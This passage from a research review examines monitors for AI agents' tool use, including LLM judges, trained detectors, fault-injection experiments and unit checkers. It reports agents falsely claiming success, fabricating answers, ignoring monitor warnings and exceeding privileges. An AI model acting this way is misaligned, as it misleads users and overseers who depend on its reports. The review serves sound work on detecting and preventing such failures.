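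But many of the disagreements came from errors in the labels. When both models disagreed with a label, two human reviewers agreed with the models 71% of the time on one set and 87% on the other. With the corrected labels, the models' accuracy rose to between 90% and 96%. These figures may overstate the models' accuracy, because the reviewers read the models' reasoning before deciding and looked only at disputed cases. The reviewers also disagreed with each other on 12% to 17% of those cases, so the correct label is not always clear.

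### Why a faithful answer can be wrong

Even a perfect groundedness check would pass the dose from the withdrawn table. The patient's record supports the weight of 68.0 kg, the table supports 1.5 mg per kg, and multiplying the two gives 102 mg. The agent wrongly assumes that the table is still in force but never states this, so a checker that splits the answer into claims would not test it.

Tests of hallucination detectors can label a true answer "hallucinated". *LatentAudit* (2026) creates hallucinated examples by keeping the question and replacing the retrieved text with text that contradicts it. In such a test, whether an answer counts as faithful depends on the text beside it. If someone put the withdrawn table next to both doses in the clinic example, 102 mg would count as faithful and 68 mg, the correct dose, would count as a hallucination, so a more accurate checker would reject the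 correct dose more reliably.

Exact versions of the check avoid a language model's errors but have the same limit. *AgentLTL* (2026) expresses groundedness as a rule that every entity in the final answer, such as an order number, must appear in an earlier tool result. Dubey built a verifier that uses the tool results an agent received to recalculate the total it reports. The verifier caught 60% of failed runs and raised no false alarms on 63 healthy ones. Adding a test that the agent had made every required call raised the detection rate to 96%. On the same runs, Dubey's statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and falsely flagged 17% of healthy runs.

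The verifier does well because someone has specified how to calculate the total from the tool results and which calls the task requires. Specifying this takes knowledge of the task, but not accounting expertise. The verifier still does not check whether the figures the tools return are correct.

Unsupported intermediate steps are a much weaker sign of a wrong result. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs of coding agents for tool calls based on false assumptions about the environment. Such calls occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of runs that solved the problem. Agents often recover from these mistakes, so a monitor that flagged every run with such a call would have a balanced accuracy of only 57%.

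### Does a capable judge already know the field?

Wang and colleagues' judge had a perfect score on 72 planted faults. This is some evidence that a frontier language model applies everything it has learned about a field when it judges an agent's work, in which case an operator would gain little from compiling a separate set of verified facts. But the faults often left contradictions in the trace, which a judge may be able to spot without knowing the field.

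In *SCICOQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) set language models the harder task of finding meaningful differences between a scientific paper and its code, such as a formula that the code implements differently. Their data include 92 real discrepancies, which they collected from bug reports and published attempts to reproduce results. The best of the 22 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 (46.7%).

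The models were much better at avoiding false reports than at finding all the discrepancies. For 20 papers in their own fields, the researchers checked the discrepancies that three of the models had reported and pooled the ones they confirmed, 129 in total.

| Model | Reported discrepancies that were real | Share of the 129 found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 51.2% |
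| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.9% | 55.8% |

Recall may be even lower than the figures in the last column, because the pool contains only discrepancies that people or models had already found. An alarm from Gemini 2.5 Pro is usually worth taking seriously, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the code matches the paper.

Lack of domain knowledge doesn't explain most of the misses. While building the data set, Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 a description of each candidate discrepancy and asked whether it existed. They checked by hand only the cases on which the two models disagreed. So Gemini 3.1 Pro could confirm many discrepancies it had missed without a hint. This supports the case for a general judge, because much of the shortfall is what Xu calls unused signal, which better models or better instructions might recover.

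The models relied on having the paper as a reference. When the researchers removed it and left only the code, the best models' recall on real discrepancies fell by an average of 19.2 percentage points, almost half of their original recall. They still found some discrepancies by using comments and documentation in the code, or what they remembered of the paper. Most of the leading models also did worst on papers from 2025, which mostly appeared after their training data ended. This is consistent with the models' memory of older papers having helped them, though the recent papers may differ in other ways too.

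Models most easily found steps that the paper described but the code lacked, which they could find by checking the code against the paper. They had the most trouble with important steps in the code that the paper didn't mention, where they had to judge which of the many undocumented details the paper should have reported. The withdrawn table is a problem of this harder type, since nothing in the trace shows which table the agent should have used.

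Judges also seem to overlook missing steps in written reasoning. *C2-Faith* (2026) removed steps from the middle of chains of reasoning and asked GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini how complete the chains were. All three rated the shortened chains as more complete than they were.

Some tests that seem relevant leave out silent errors, in which a program runs to the end but gives a wrong result. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Stop at One Error?*, planted bugs in data-analysis programs but kept only the programs that crashed. DeepSeek-V3 identified the faulty line in 48.3% of programs with one bug and 15.1% of programs with several. These figures measure only how well a model can trace a known crash.

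Newer models have replaced most of the judges in these studies and may score higher. The studies also cover only computer science and news, and none compares a judge with a pharmacist, a lawyer or an auditor. They support a limited answer to the objection: a general model has enough knowledge to catch many errors, but an operator can't assume that it has applied that knowledge, or that its knowledge includes changes made after its training.

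### False claims of success

Advani's study of false claims of success shows that AI judges can do badly even with a full description of the task. Its main data were 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which agents handle customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company. The agents used models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

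The benchmark decides whether a run succeeded by comparing the final state of a simulated database with the state that the task requires. By that standard, 1,730 runs failed. Advani then classified the failed runs by searching the agent's last message in each one for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I'm unable to". This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. A human reviewer agreed with the classification in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

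Just under half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks were false successes. Across models, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason in writing that an action must have worked instead of checking. In the telephone tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the system's state, only 3% of failures were false successes. This is consistent with independent checks discouraging false claims, but the evidence comes from one set of tasks and just 15 such runs.

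Advani had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini judge about 300 runs. The prompts included a checklist and an instruction to go through the run turn by turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best at telling false successes from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.640 when Advani hid the agent's closing message. With that message visible, it scored 0.576. Also giving it the full task specification, including the expected actions, raised the score only to 0.632.

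The improvement from hiding the closing message fits Advani's finding that judges rely on confident wording. So does a comparison of failed runs, in which judges were more likely to rate a run as completed if the agent claimed success than if it admitted failure.

Advani also reports a test on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate personal apps by writing code, but it doesn't show that judges are worse than a trained detector at recognising failure. All the runs in the test had failed. The detector had to separate agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure, and it had an AUROC of 0.95. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and the best of them had an AUROC of 0.54. A perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5.

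### What a detector learns from verified outcomes

The simple detectors that beat the judges on tau2-bench count the words and word pairs in a run and weight each one, learning the weights from runs whose outcomes were determined from the database. A version that uses decision trees had an AUROC of 0.825 on tasks outside its training data, and a version that uses a weighted sum had 0.849. The tree version takes about a millisecond per run, while a judge call takes about four seconds.

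These detectors can get most of their signal from parts of the run other than the closing message. Every false success contains a claim of completion by definition, and a true success need not, so the detectors could have simply relearned the phrases Advani used to label the runs. But when Advani removed the closing message from the training text, the AUROC on randomly split data fell only from 0.932 to 0.924.

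Advani calculated how the methods would perform if a person reviewed only the most suspicious runs. The table compares the tree-based detector with the best judge.

| Share of runs reviewed | False successes the detector found | Detector's alarms that were right | False successes the judge found | Judge's alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
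| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

From these figures, Advani concludes that the detector finds four to eight times as many false successes as the judge for the same review effort. The comparison isn't quite fair. The table implies that false successes made up about 7% of the runs used to score the detector, but about 45% of those used to score the judge. If 45% of runs are false successes, a person who reviews 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes, even if a perfect judge picks those runs.

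If only 7% of the judge's runs were false successes, its error rates in the table imply that it would find about 8%, 16% and 29% of them at the three levels of review. The detector's advantage would then shrink to between three and seven times, which is still large.

The detector's performance depends heavily on the type of task it was trained on. It worked well on models it had not seen, with an average AUROC of 0.913. But when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to 0.67, and to 0.70 for the weighted sum. The words that accompany a false success differ partly between businesses.

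Dubey's statistical monitor, which learns only from healthy runs, is even more sensitive to its setting. When calibrated on one model and tested on another doing the same tasks, it had an AUROC of 0.527 and raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model raised the AUROC to 0.885. The monitor also detects unusual actions better than wrong content. On a benchmark that Dubey did not build, it caught 51% of runs in which an agent used more privileges than it should have, but only 4% of runs with inaccurate information.

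This contrast fits Karbasi and colleagues' theorems on the value of labelled errors. The labels also give Advani's detector its knowledge of the field. Its method is generic, but somebody had to specify the correct final state of the database for every task. A clinic could train such a detector on doses a pharmacist had verified, and the detector might learn that a weight without a unit often precedes a wrong dose. As at South, though, the labels would be out of date once the clinic withdrew a table.

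A fairly small number of labels from a new setting can improve the detector. With 50 to 100 labelled examples each of false success and honest failure from the new business, the weighted-sum version's AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.79 and 0.83. Collecting that many examples is practical in tau2-bench because false successes are common there, but it would be harder where errors are rare. If only one dose in 1,000 were wrong, for example, a clinic would have to check about 50,000 doses at random to find 50 wrong ones.

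## Experiments that plant faults in an agent's tool calls

Records of failed runs can't show how much harm a particular error does. The runs in which an agent looked up the wrong patient may also have harder requests or weaker models, which would make them fail more often anyway. An experimenter can separate these effects by running each task twice with the same model and changing one thing, such as the patient's identifier, in one of the runs. Any difference in error rates beyond chance then comes from that change. The experimenter also knows which runs contain the fault, so they can count a monitor's misses and false alarms. Such an experiment can't show how common the fault is in real use, because the experimenter decides how many faults to plant and of what kind.

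### One wrong argument

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) used this design on agents that answer questions with simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. The software changed one argument in an agent's first tool call before running it, such as replacing London with Manchester, one patient's identifier with another's, or a drug with a related one. The new value always fitted the tool's schema, so the agent received a proper result for the wrong city or patient. It could recover only by noticing this and repeating the call.

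Most of the simulated tools always return the same result for the same arguments, so Gurram could work out what a correct answer had to contain. A deterministic validator, which uses no language model, checked whether the agent had called the right tools, used the right arguments, left the system in the right state, and given an answer whose values were supported by the correct tool results.

The comparison covers 1,085 pairs of runs by seven models. Only the run with the planted argument was wrong in 286 pairs, and only the clean run was wrong in 47, which shows how much runs of the same task can differ by chance. The error rate therefore rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of (286 − 47)/1,085 = 22.0 percentage points. In 157 of the 286 pairs, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument.

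The increase was 44.7 points in the 376 pairs where the corrupted run made at least one tool call and all its calls matched their schemas. This figure is weaker evidence of causation because the pairs were selected based on what happened in the corrupted run.

The planted argument barely changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate, which was about 95% with or without it. This was only because the model called no tool in 165 of its 175 corrupted runs and usually made up an answer or left the task incomplete. Someone who looked only at the fault's effect would wrongly conclude that the model was very robust.

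Gurram also had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the same pairs by majority vote. By that measure, the planted argument raised the error rate by only 2.5 points, which could be chance. With a simple text-matching score, the error rate even fell by 3.2 points, since an answer about the wrong city still shares words with the reference text.

The judges compared each answer with a stored text such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which describes the task but gives no temperature, while the validator had the correct tool result. The gap between 22.0 and 2.5 points therefore doesn't show that language models are poor judges in general. Three human annotators did no better with the same texts. They agreed closely with one another, but their majority verdict differed from the validator's on 18 of 85 runs. The correct tool results supported the validator in 16 of those cases and the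 annotators in none.

### Errors in the answer key

The benchmark also came with reference solutions, which list the tool calls an agent should make. Gurram checked 945 of them and found that 360 (38%) contradicted the task. The program that generated the tasks had often drawn one random value for the question and another for the solution, so a question might specify a three-day forecast and its solution a five-day one.

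Gurram rebuilt the solutions from the questions. The agents' accuracy on clean runs was 46.8% against the rebuilt solutions and would have been 27.5% against the stored ones. A monitor that enforced the stored solutions would have blocked many correct results, so an operator can't treat reference facts as verified just because they came with the system.

### A monitor that counts errors

Gurram then tested a rule-based monitor that can make an agent abstain from answering. One rule makes the agent abstain when a run produces a second tool or schema error, and another when the answer contains a number that no tool returned.

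The error-counting rule fired on 3.2% of 374 runs with a planted wrong argument and on 3.5% of the same tasks without one. Its miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to about 100%, so it does no better than chance. The planted arguments produce no errors for the rule to count, because a call runs normally whether the city is Manchester or London.

With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor as a whole abstained on a third of the tasks and cut the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%, according to the text-matching score. Abstaining on the same number of tasks at random would have achieved most of that drop, lowering the share to 37.1%, because a task left unanswered can't count as wrong.

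The validator's scores were even less favourable to the monitor. The monitor abstained on 186 of the tasks that the validator could score, and without the monitor the agent got 100 of those wrong. The agent got 70% of all the tasks wrong, so 186 tasks chosen at random would have included about 130 errors. Results vary between runs, so the monitor may not be worse than chance, but there is no sign that it abstained more often on tasks the agent would get wrong.

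All these figures depend on one harness, the program that runs an agent's tool calls. Gurram's harness didn't give agents a list of the parameters each tool takes, and it accepted final answers written before the tool ran. With the parameter lists, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on clean runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The tools were also simulated, and most of the models are several generations old. Newer agents may notice a wrong city more often. The error counter's failure is more likely to persist, because a valid call produces no error however capable the agent is.

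### Faults that clear and faults that persist

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) planted faults in what tools return. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that use 270 simulated tools. It runs each task without a fault and with four kinds of fault. An explicit fault is one that the tool reports, for example with an error code. An implicit fault is a faulty result in a valid format, such as a negative stock count. Both explicit and implicit faults can either clear when the agent calls the tool again or persist, which makes four kinds.

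The table shows how often agents recovered, averaged over nine models. Agents could recover by repeating the call, finding another way to complete the task or, if the task had become impossible, stopping.

| | Fault clears on retry | Fault persists |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81% | 38% |
| Implicit | 28% | 18% |

The agents in this table had a prompt that warned them of tool failures. Without it, they did much worse on implicit faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71% of tasks when nothing was wrong, but only 7% with an implicit fault that would have cleared on retry. The warning raised that 7% to 43%, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate from 6% to 28%. A negative stock count is visibly wrong, so much of this failure is what Xu calls unused signal, which the warning helps agents use.

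Dip and colleagues tried a cruder remedy on ToolMaze, sending every call twice and keeping the second result. For seven open-weight models, this raised task success from 39.9% to 60.4% when the implicit fault affected only the first call, but only from 25.6% to 27.0% when the fault persisted. It also repeated 2.36 actions per run, such as bookings, payments and messages. Retrying is therefore a good response to a temporary fault in a tool that only reads data.

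### Rules learned from clean runs

A monitor can also learn what a tool's results normally look like. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) built a program that, like Daikon, learns rules from tool results in fault-free ToolMaze runs. It might learn that a price is always positive, that a currency is always one of a few codes, or that the flight number in a result matches the one in the request. It also looks for pairs of numbers that are linearly related. The program needs at least two to four examples to learn a rule, depending on the rule's type. It found 15,041 rules in 400 runs within seconds, without using a language model. Each task was monitored using only rules learned from other tasks.

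These learned checks flagged 79.6% of implicit faults and raised false alarms on 1.39% of correct results. An earlier version that checked only schemas caught 55% and raised false alarms on 18%. Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over many tool calls, and 14 of 114 clean runs had at least one false alarm.

When a rule is broken, the monitor leaves the result in place and attaches a note that names the rule and lists tools the agent could use to recover. The agent can ignore the note. Across four DeepSeek and Qwen models, these notes raised the number of completed tasks from 35 to 90 out of 320 (10.9% to 28.1%).

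The list of tools seems to account for much of this gain. In a separate experiment, Panthi and Abdelfattah attached a general warning to every tool result. Agents given only the warning did about as well as agents without it, and adding the list raised completion by 11.4 points. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect of the warning.

The 79.6% also depends on the kinds of fault in ToolMaze. Panthi and Abdelfattah obtained a second set of faults, modelled on reported incidents, from an author who had not seen the types of rule the monitor uses. The monitor caught about 46% of them. With one of the two models tested, it caught 25 of 30 faults that changed structured values, but only 6 of 27 that altered text in a plausible way. The notes didn't raise the completion rate on tasks with these faults, although agents already completed about two thirds of those tasks without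 the notes.

Learned rules go out of date just as an expert's labels do. If the program had learned from a clinic's records that the dose is 1.5 mg per kg of body weight, and the clinic then switched to 1.0 mg per kg, the program would flag the correct 68 mg dose for a 68 kg patient and accept the outdated 102 mg.

### APIs that ignore part of a question

Dip and colleagues studied faults that leave nothing odd in the result. They queried 15 public research APIs, sometimes with the documented filter name and sometimes with a plausible misspelling or wrong name. Ten ignored at least one wrong name and returned the count for the whole collection with a success code. ChEMBL, a database of molecules, reported 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225. Some APIs also silently ignored a mistyped filter value or returned fewer records per page than requested. In total, 11 of the 15 failed silently in at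 least one of these ways. The tests did not measure how often agents make such mistakes.

SilentGuard, the researchers' system, uses the count test from the sample catalogue, which they call the count identity. If *N*(*A* and *B*) is the number of records that meet both conditions, then

*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*).

In a small example, six of ten tissue samples come from tumours. Four of the tumour samples have the quality label "pass", one has "fail" and one has "pass-pending". Of the other four samples, three have "pass" and one has "fail". An agent asks how many tumour samples have the label "pass", and the correct answer is 4.

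| What the API does | Tumour and "pass" | Tumour and not "pass" | Tumour | Does the identity hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 4 | 2 | 6 | Yes, 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Ignores the quality filter | 6 | 6 | 6 | No, 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Ignores the tissue filter | 7 | 3 | 10 | Yes, 7 + 3 = 10 |
| Accepts any label that starts with "pass" | 5 | 1 | 6 | Yes, 5 + 1 = 6 |

The test misses the ignored tissue filter because it varies only the quality condition. If the harness varies the tissue condition instead, the API returns 7 for "pass" and tumour, 7 for "pass" and not tumour, and 7 for "pass" alone. The two parts now add up to 14 instead of 7. SilentGuard therefore tests every condition in turn, which takes two extra queries per condition. Neither version of the test catches the last fault, because the API misreads "pass" in the same way every time.

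The count identity is an exact check only if every record has a value for each condition and the data don't change between queries. Dip and colleagues tried it on a small sample of 25 queries to live APIs, and it held for all of them.

In their main experiment, agents had to count how many of a catalogue's 400 records met two or three conditions, while the API had one of six persistent faults. The table compares the detectors from all these studies.

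| Detector | Planted fault | Fired with the fault | Fired without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurram's error counter | Wrong argument | 3.2% of runs | 3.5% of runs |
| Panthi and Abdelfattah's learned rules | Implicit faults in ToolMaze | 79.6% of results | 1.39% of results |
| The same method | Wrong counts | 3.5% of runs | 6.2% of runs |
| LLM judge that sees the count check's results | Wrong counts | 82.4% of runs | 13.9% of runs |
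| Count identity | Wrong counts | 97.2% of results | 0% of results |

The learned rules work well on ToolMaze. But they fail to catch wrong counts, because a wrong count is still a positive whole number in the right field.

### Evidence, permission and enforcement

An agent can still give a wrong answer after a monitor detects an error. Without a monitor, the seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the runs with a fault. Dip and colleagues then varied what the monitor knew and what happened after an alarm.

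They first tested a judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b, with and without the results of the count check. Without those results, agents gave wrong answers in 71.7% of runs when the judge only advised them and in 70.8% when the harness blocked any count the judge had flagged. Blocking made little difference because the judge had no evidence. When the judge had the results, the rate of wrong answers fell to 6.1% with blocking but was still 71.2% with advice alone. In 77.4% of the runs that the judge flagged, the agent reported the flagged count anyway.

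Agents did notice such warnings. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on clean runs to 0.43 when an earlier version of the count check warned them, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. But by default they still gave a number. A short prompt that allowed them to answer "cannot be determined" made a large difference when they also received a warning. With the same prompt but no warning, 73.3% of answers were wrong.

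SilentGuard takes the decision away from the agent. If a count fails the check twice, the harness removes it from the result. The harness then accepts only a count that has passed the check, and it records the count as unknown after rejecting two other answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers under each arrangement, including results for three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

| Model | No monitor | Warning | Warning and permission to abstain | Harness withholds the count |
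|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of seven open models | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Permission worked better for some models than for others. With it, the open models averaged 18.2% but ranged from 0% to 59%, whereas withholding left no open model above 4%. Sol was the most likely to report a wrong count without a monitor, but it responded well to a warning. Terra and Luna often didn't, so an operator can't assume that a newer model will act on a warning.

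Warnings also made the GPT-5.6 models too cautious. Their average accuracy on clean tasks was 92.1% without a monitor, 71.8% with warnings and 98.1% under SilentGuard. When the researchers told the models to run the count check themselves, they gave few wrong answers but got only 20.4% of the clean tasks right. All three models come from one company. The researchers can't release the logs because the runs took place on the internal platform of the biotechnology company Genentech, so others would have to repeat the experiment to confirm these figures.

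Panthi and Abdelfattah's notes helped even though agents could ignore them, while warnings had only a weak effect here. The difference is probably because ToolMaze often provides another tool for the same job. In the counting tasks, abstaining was usually the only right response, and agents rarely chose it unless told they could. Giving agents recovery tools along with the warning reduced wrong answers to 37.2%, mainly because agents abstained more often.

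Whether a harness should withhold a result also depends on how reliable the check is. SilentGuard estimates the false-alarm rate of a learned rule that has held in *n* clean examples as 1/(*n* + 2). It withholds a result only if this rate is at most 1%, so a rule needs at least 98 clean examples. No rule in the ToolMaze runs had more than 52, so the harness only warned in those runs. In a trial on 80 ToolMaze tasks, the success rate was 33.5% with warnings and 32.1% with withholding, which suggests that the choice made little difference.

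### What withholding costs

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. In runs with a fault, it recorded the count as unknown 95.8% of the time. Correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because a faulty API sometimes returns the right number by luck and SilentGuard withholds that too. Accuracy on clean runs was 84.9% with and without SilentGuard.

SilentGuard's effect for an operator depends on how common faults are. If a quarter of runs have a fault, agents without a monitor answer 90% of the tasks, and 24.6% of those answers are wrong. With SilentGuard, agents answer 67% of the tasks, and 3.3% of those answers are wrong. Per 1,000 tasks, SilentGuard avoids about 200 wrong answers and loses about 35 correct ones.

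The trade-off is less favourable for faults that the designers didn't anticipate. After finalising the method, Dip and colleagues wrote six new types of fault and tested the harness on 216 counts without a language model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. All the remaining wrong answers came from two faults that can leave the count identity intact. One made the API match words by their stem, and the other made it count some records twice.

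SilentGuard withheld 122 of these counts, of which 79 were wrong. The other 43 were right, like the original answers in Chen and colleagues' equation example.

A harness could try to repair the count instead of withholding it. Dip and colleagues tested a version that calculates the count by another route and releases it if that route passes its own check. On the original faults, this gave correct answers in 57.3% of runs and wrong ones in 3.0%. But on the new faults, it gave 102 wrong answers out of 216 and marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified, which would give a user more reason to trust them than an ordinary wrong answer.

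### Knowing the interface without knowing the field

None of the successful checks in these experiments needed expert knowledge of medicine or biology. A monitor could catch the faulty arguments Gurram planted by comparing the city or patient in the tool call with the one in the user's request. Gurram suggests such a check, but tried it only in a replay whose setup partly ensured its success.

Some checks need only the interface's documentation. In another experiment, Dip and colleagues gave agents instructions for nine real research APIs, with one filter misnamed in each. The open models gave wrong counts in 89.8% of runs. A check that rejected any parameter missing from the API's own published list cut this to 21.0% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 70.8%. Here the check helped agents recover instead of making them abstain, because they could rewrite the query with a valid parameter.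 It was weaker on APIs that take filters inside a single line of search text, because the published parameter list doesn't cover those filters.

The parameter list also didn't help when the instructions for one API named the right filter but gave the wrong date format, and all answers were wrong. SilentGuard also has a check that changes a filter's value and tests whether the count changes too. With this check, wrong answers fell to 20.0%, but agents mostly abstained.

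These checks rely on the API's own answers, so they can't catch an API whose wrong answers agree with each other. Dip and colleagues built an API that inflated every count and adjusted its other answers to satisfy the count identity. SilentGuard caught 2.8% of the wrong counts.

This kind of check has the same limit when the clinic applies it to weights. Suppose the clinic's record service lets the agent choose a unit. If the harness requests a patient's weight in kilograms and then in pounds, and gets 150 both times, the service must have ignored the unit, because the second number should be about 2.2 times the first. But if a nurse typed a weight of 150 pounds into the field for kilograms, the service would return 150 kg and correctly convert it to 331 pounds. The wrong weight would pass the check because the interface works as documented.

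## Studies of unit errors in code and records

A weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms is one of four kinds of unit error, and a monitor needs different information to catch each kind.

| Kind of error | Example | What a monitor must know |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible dimensions | Adding metres to seconds | The dimension of each value, such as length or time |
| Same dimension, different unit | Reading pounds as kilograms | The unit of each value |
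| Wrong scale | Reading thousands of dollars as dollars | The multiplier, which often appears only in a table's heading |
| Same dimension, different quantity | Using a torque as an energy | What each value measures |

Torque and energy are the hardest to tell apart. Torque, a turning force, is measured in newton metres and energy in joules, but both units reduce to kg·m²/s². A monitor that compares units in this reduced form cannot distinguish them.

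### Dimensional analysis

Dimensional analysis catches incompatible dimensions. It describes each quantity by the exponents of its base units. With kilograms, metres and seconds in that order, a speed is (0, 1, −1) and a force, in kg·m/s², is (1, 1, −2). A checker carries these exponents through a calculation with two rules:

- When a program multiplies two quantities, add their exponents. When it divides them, subtract.
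- When a program adds, subtracts or compares two quantities, their exponents must be equal.

Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum (2017), in *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations*, give an example from a robot's path-planning software, which adds the squares of forces to the square of a torque. A torque is a force times a distance, so its exponents are (1, 1, −2) + (0, 1, 0) = (1, 2, −2). Squaring a quantity doubles its exponents:

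force²: (2, 2, −4)

torque²: (2, 4, −4)

The exponents for metres differ, so the sum makes no physical sense. The program still compiles because the language treats both values as ordinary numbers.

Running a program doesn't always expose such an error. *Artifact (software + dataset) for "Phys"*, which accompanies a later checker called Phys, describes a robot program that should calculate √(*x*² + *y*²) but calculates √(*x*² + *y* + *y*). The result is right when *y* is 2, because 2 × 2 and 2 + 2 are both 4. Dimensional analysis catches the error for any *y*, because the formula adds metres to square metres.

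The dosing error passes this test. A dose of 1.5 mg per kg is one mass divided by another, so its exponents cancel to zero. Multiplying it by a weight gives a mass, the correct dimension for a dose, whether the weight is in pounds or kilograms.

Taylor, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SA4U*, closed this gap by also recording the size of each unit as a base-10 logarithm. These scales add when units multiply. Relative to a gram, a milligram has a scale of −3, a kilogram 3 and a pound 2.66. The scale of "mg per kg" is therefore −3 − 3 = −6, and the two readings of the weight give:

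weight in kilograms: −6 + 3 = −3, which is the scale of milligrams

weight in pounds: −6 + 2.66 = −3.34, which is not

A monitor that expects milligrams can flag and correct the second result. A scale of −3.34 corresponds to a unit of 0.4536 mg, so 225 units equal 102 mg, the right dose.

All of this requires the weight to have a unit. If the record contains only "150", the checker has no exponents or scale to work with. Ore and colleagues' program marks the unit of such a value as unknown, along with the unit of any product that includes it. The dose would then have an unknown unit, and the program would find no contradiction. Ore and colleagues considered treating values with unknown units as plain numbers in multiplications, but this leads to many false alarms. In additions, the program assumes that a value with an unknown unit has the same unit as the known one. If 150 with no unit were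 added to 68 kg, the program would assume kilograms, as the dosing agent did.

### Checkers for robot software

Robot programs are a good test of dimensional analysis because they are full of physical quantities, but programmers rarely label the units. Ore and colleagues' checker, Phriky, avoids the need for labels by using the shared libraries of the Robot Operating System (ROS), which many robot programs use to exchange measurements. It took them three to four days to look up the units of 246 items in these libraries. Phriky could then check any program that used the libraries.

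Phriky checked 213 open-source systems totaling more than 900,000 lines of code and found inconsistent units in 11% of them. Of its high-confidence reports, 87% were correct. A few days of work on a shared interface therefore produced a check that hundreds of teams could use, without anyone studying what each robot was for.

The main weakness is coverage. Kate, Ore and colleagues (2018) found that Phriky could assign units to only a small fraction of the variables outside the shared libraries. Its successor, Phys, also infers units from variable names, but Taylor and colleagues point out that a variable called "altitude" may be in metres or centimetres.

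A real mismatch may also be harmless. *Is it a Bug?*, by Canelas, Tabor and colleagues, examined 180 mismatches that Phys reported in ROS programs. Some came from programs for robots that steer by driving their left and right wheels at different speeds. These programs combine a forward speed in metres per second with a turning rate in radians per second. The units do differ, but combining them is deliberate and standard practice in the field. A checker needs the conventions of robotics as well as the rules of physics to distinguish these cases from bugs.

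Taylor and colleagues built their checker, SA4U, for drones. They cite earlier work in which unit errors made up over 10% of the bugs in drone firmware, and over 30% of those errors caused crashes. One source of confusion is MAVLink, a standard format for messages between a drone and its pilot's computer, which gives distances in metres in more than 450 fields and in centimetres in another 35.

SA4U takes the units of these fields from MAVLink's definitions. For other variables, it runs the drone in a simulator and compares their values with quantities whose units are known. For example, if a variable is always 100 times the simulated altitude in metres, SA4U infers that it is in centimetres.

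SA4U found 14 previously unknown bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used drone programs, and five of six known bugs. Phys found none of the 14, even after the researchers gave it the MAVLink units. Only two of the bugs mixed units of the same dimension, as when a driver failed to convert milliseconds to microseconds. Most involved a frame of reference, meaning what a measurement is relative to. In one, ArduPilot treated the angle to an obstacle as relative to the drone, although the message could give it relative to something else. Such an angle has the right unit but is the wrong quantity, like a torque used as an energy. SA4U could catch the error because MAVLink's definitions specify which frame applies.

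SA4U also raises many false alarms. In five randomly chosen files, 12 of its 32 reports were wrong. Some false alarms occur because it infers the wrong unit from the simulation, such as centimetres for an altitude in metres.

### How often language models get units wrong

The rate of unit errors depends heavily on the task. On *CMPhysBench* (2025), a test of condensed matter physics, each of 17 models made at most six errors of unit or dimension, but between 123 and 325 errors by misusing a concept or physical model. Unit errors are much more common in some tasks that require a conversion.

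In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) took 1,000 short word problems and restated the quantities in a smaller unit, such as centimetres, while still asking for the answer in the original unit. Four of the five systems tested, versions of Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS-20B, answered 97.1% to 99.9% of the restated problems correctly. The fifth, Mistral Small 4, fell from 98.0% on the original wording to 69.9%. When asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, it calculated 3,630 centimetres and then answered "3630 meters" instead of 36.3. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000.

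Mistral was 98.0% accurate when adding two volumes but only 44.3% accurate when multiplying a length, as with the boards. An operator who tested it only on volumes would have concluded that it converts units reliably. All five systems were compressed open models, and Mistral ran with its reasoning mode off, so stronger models may do better.

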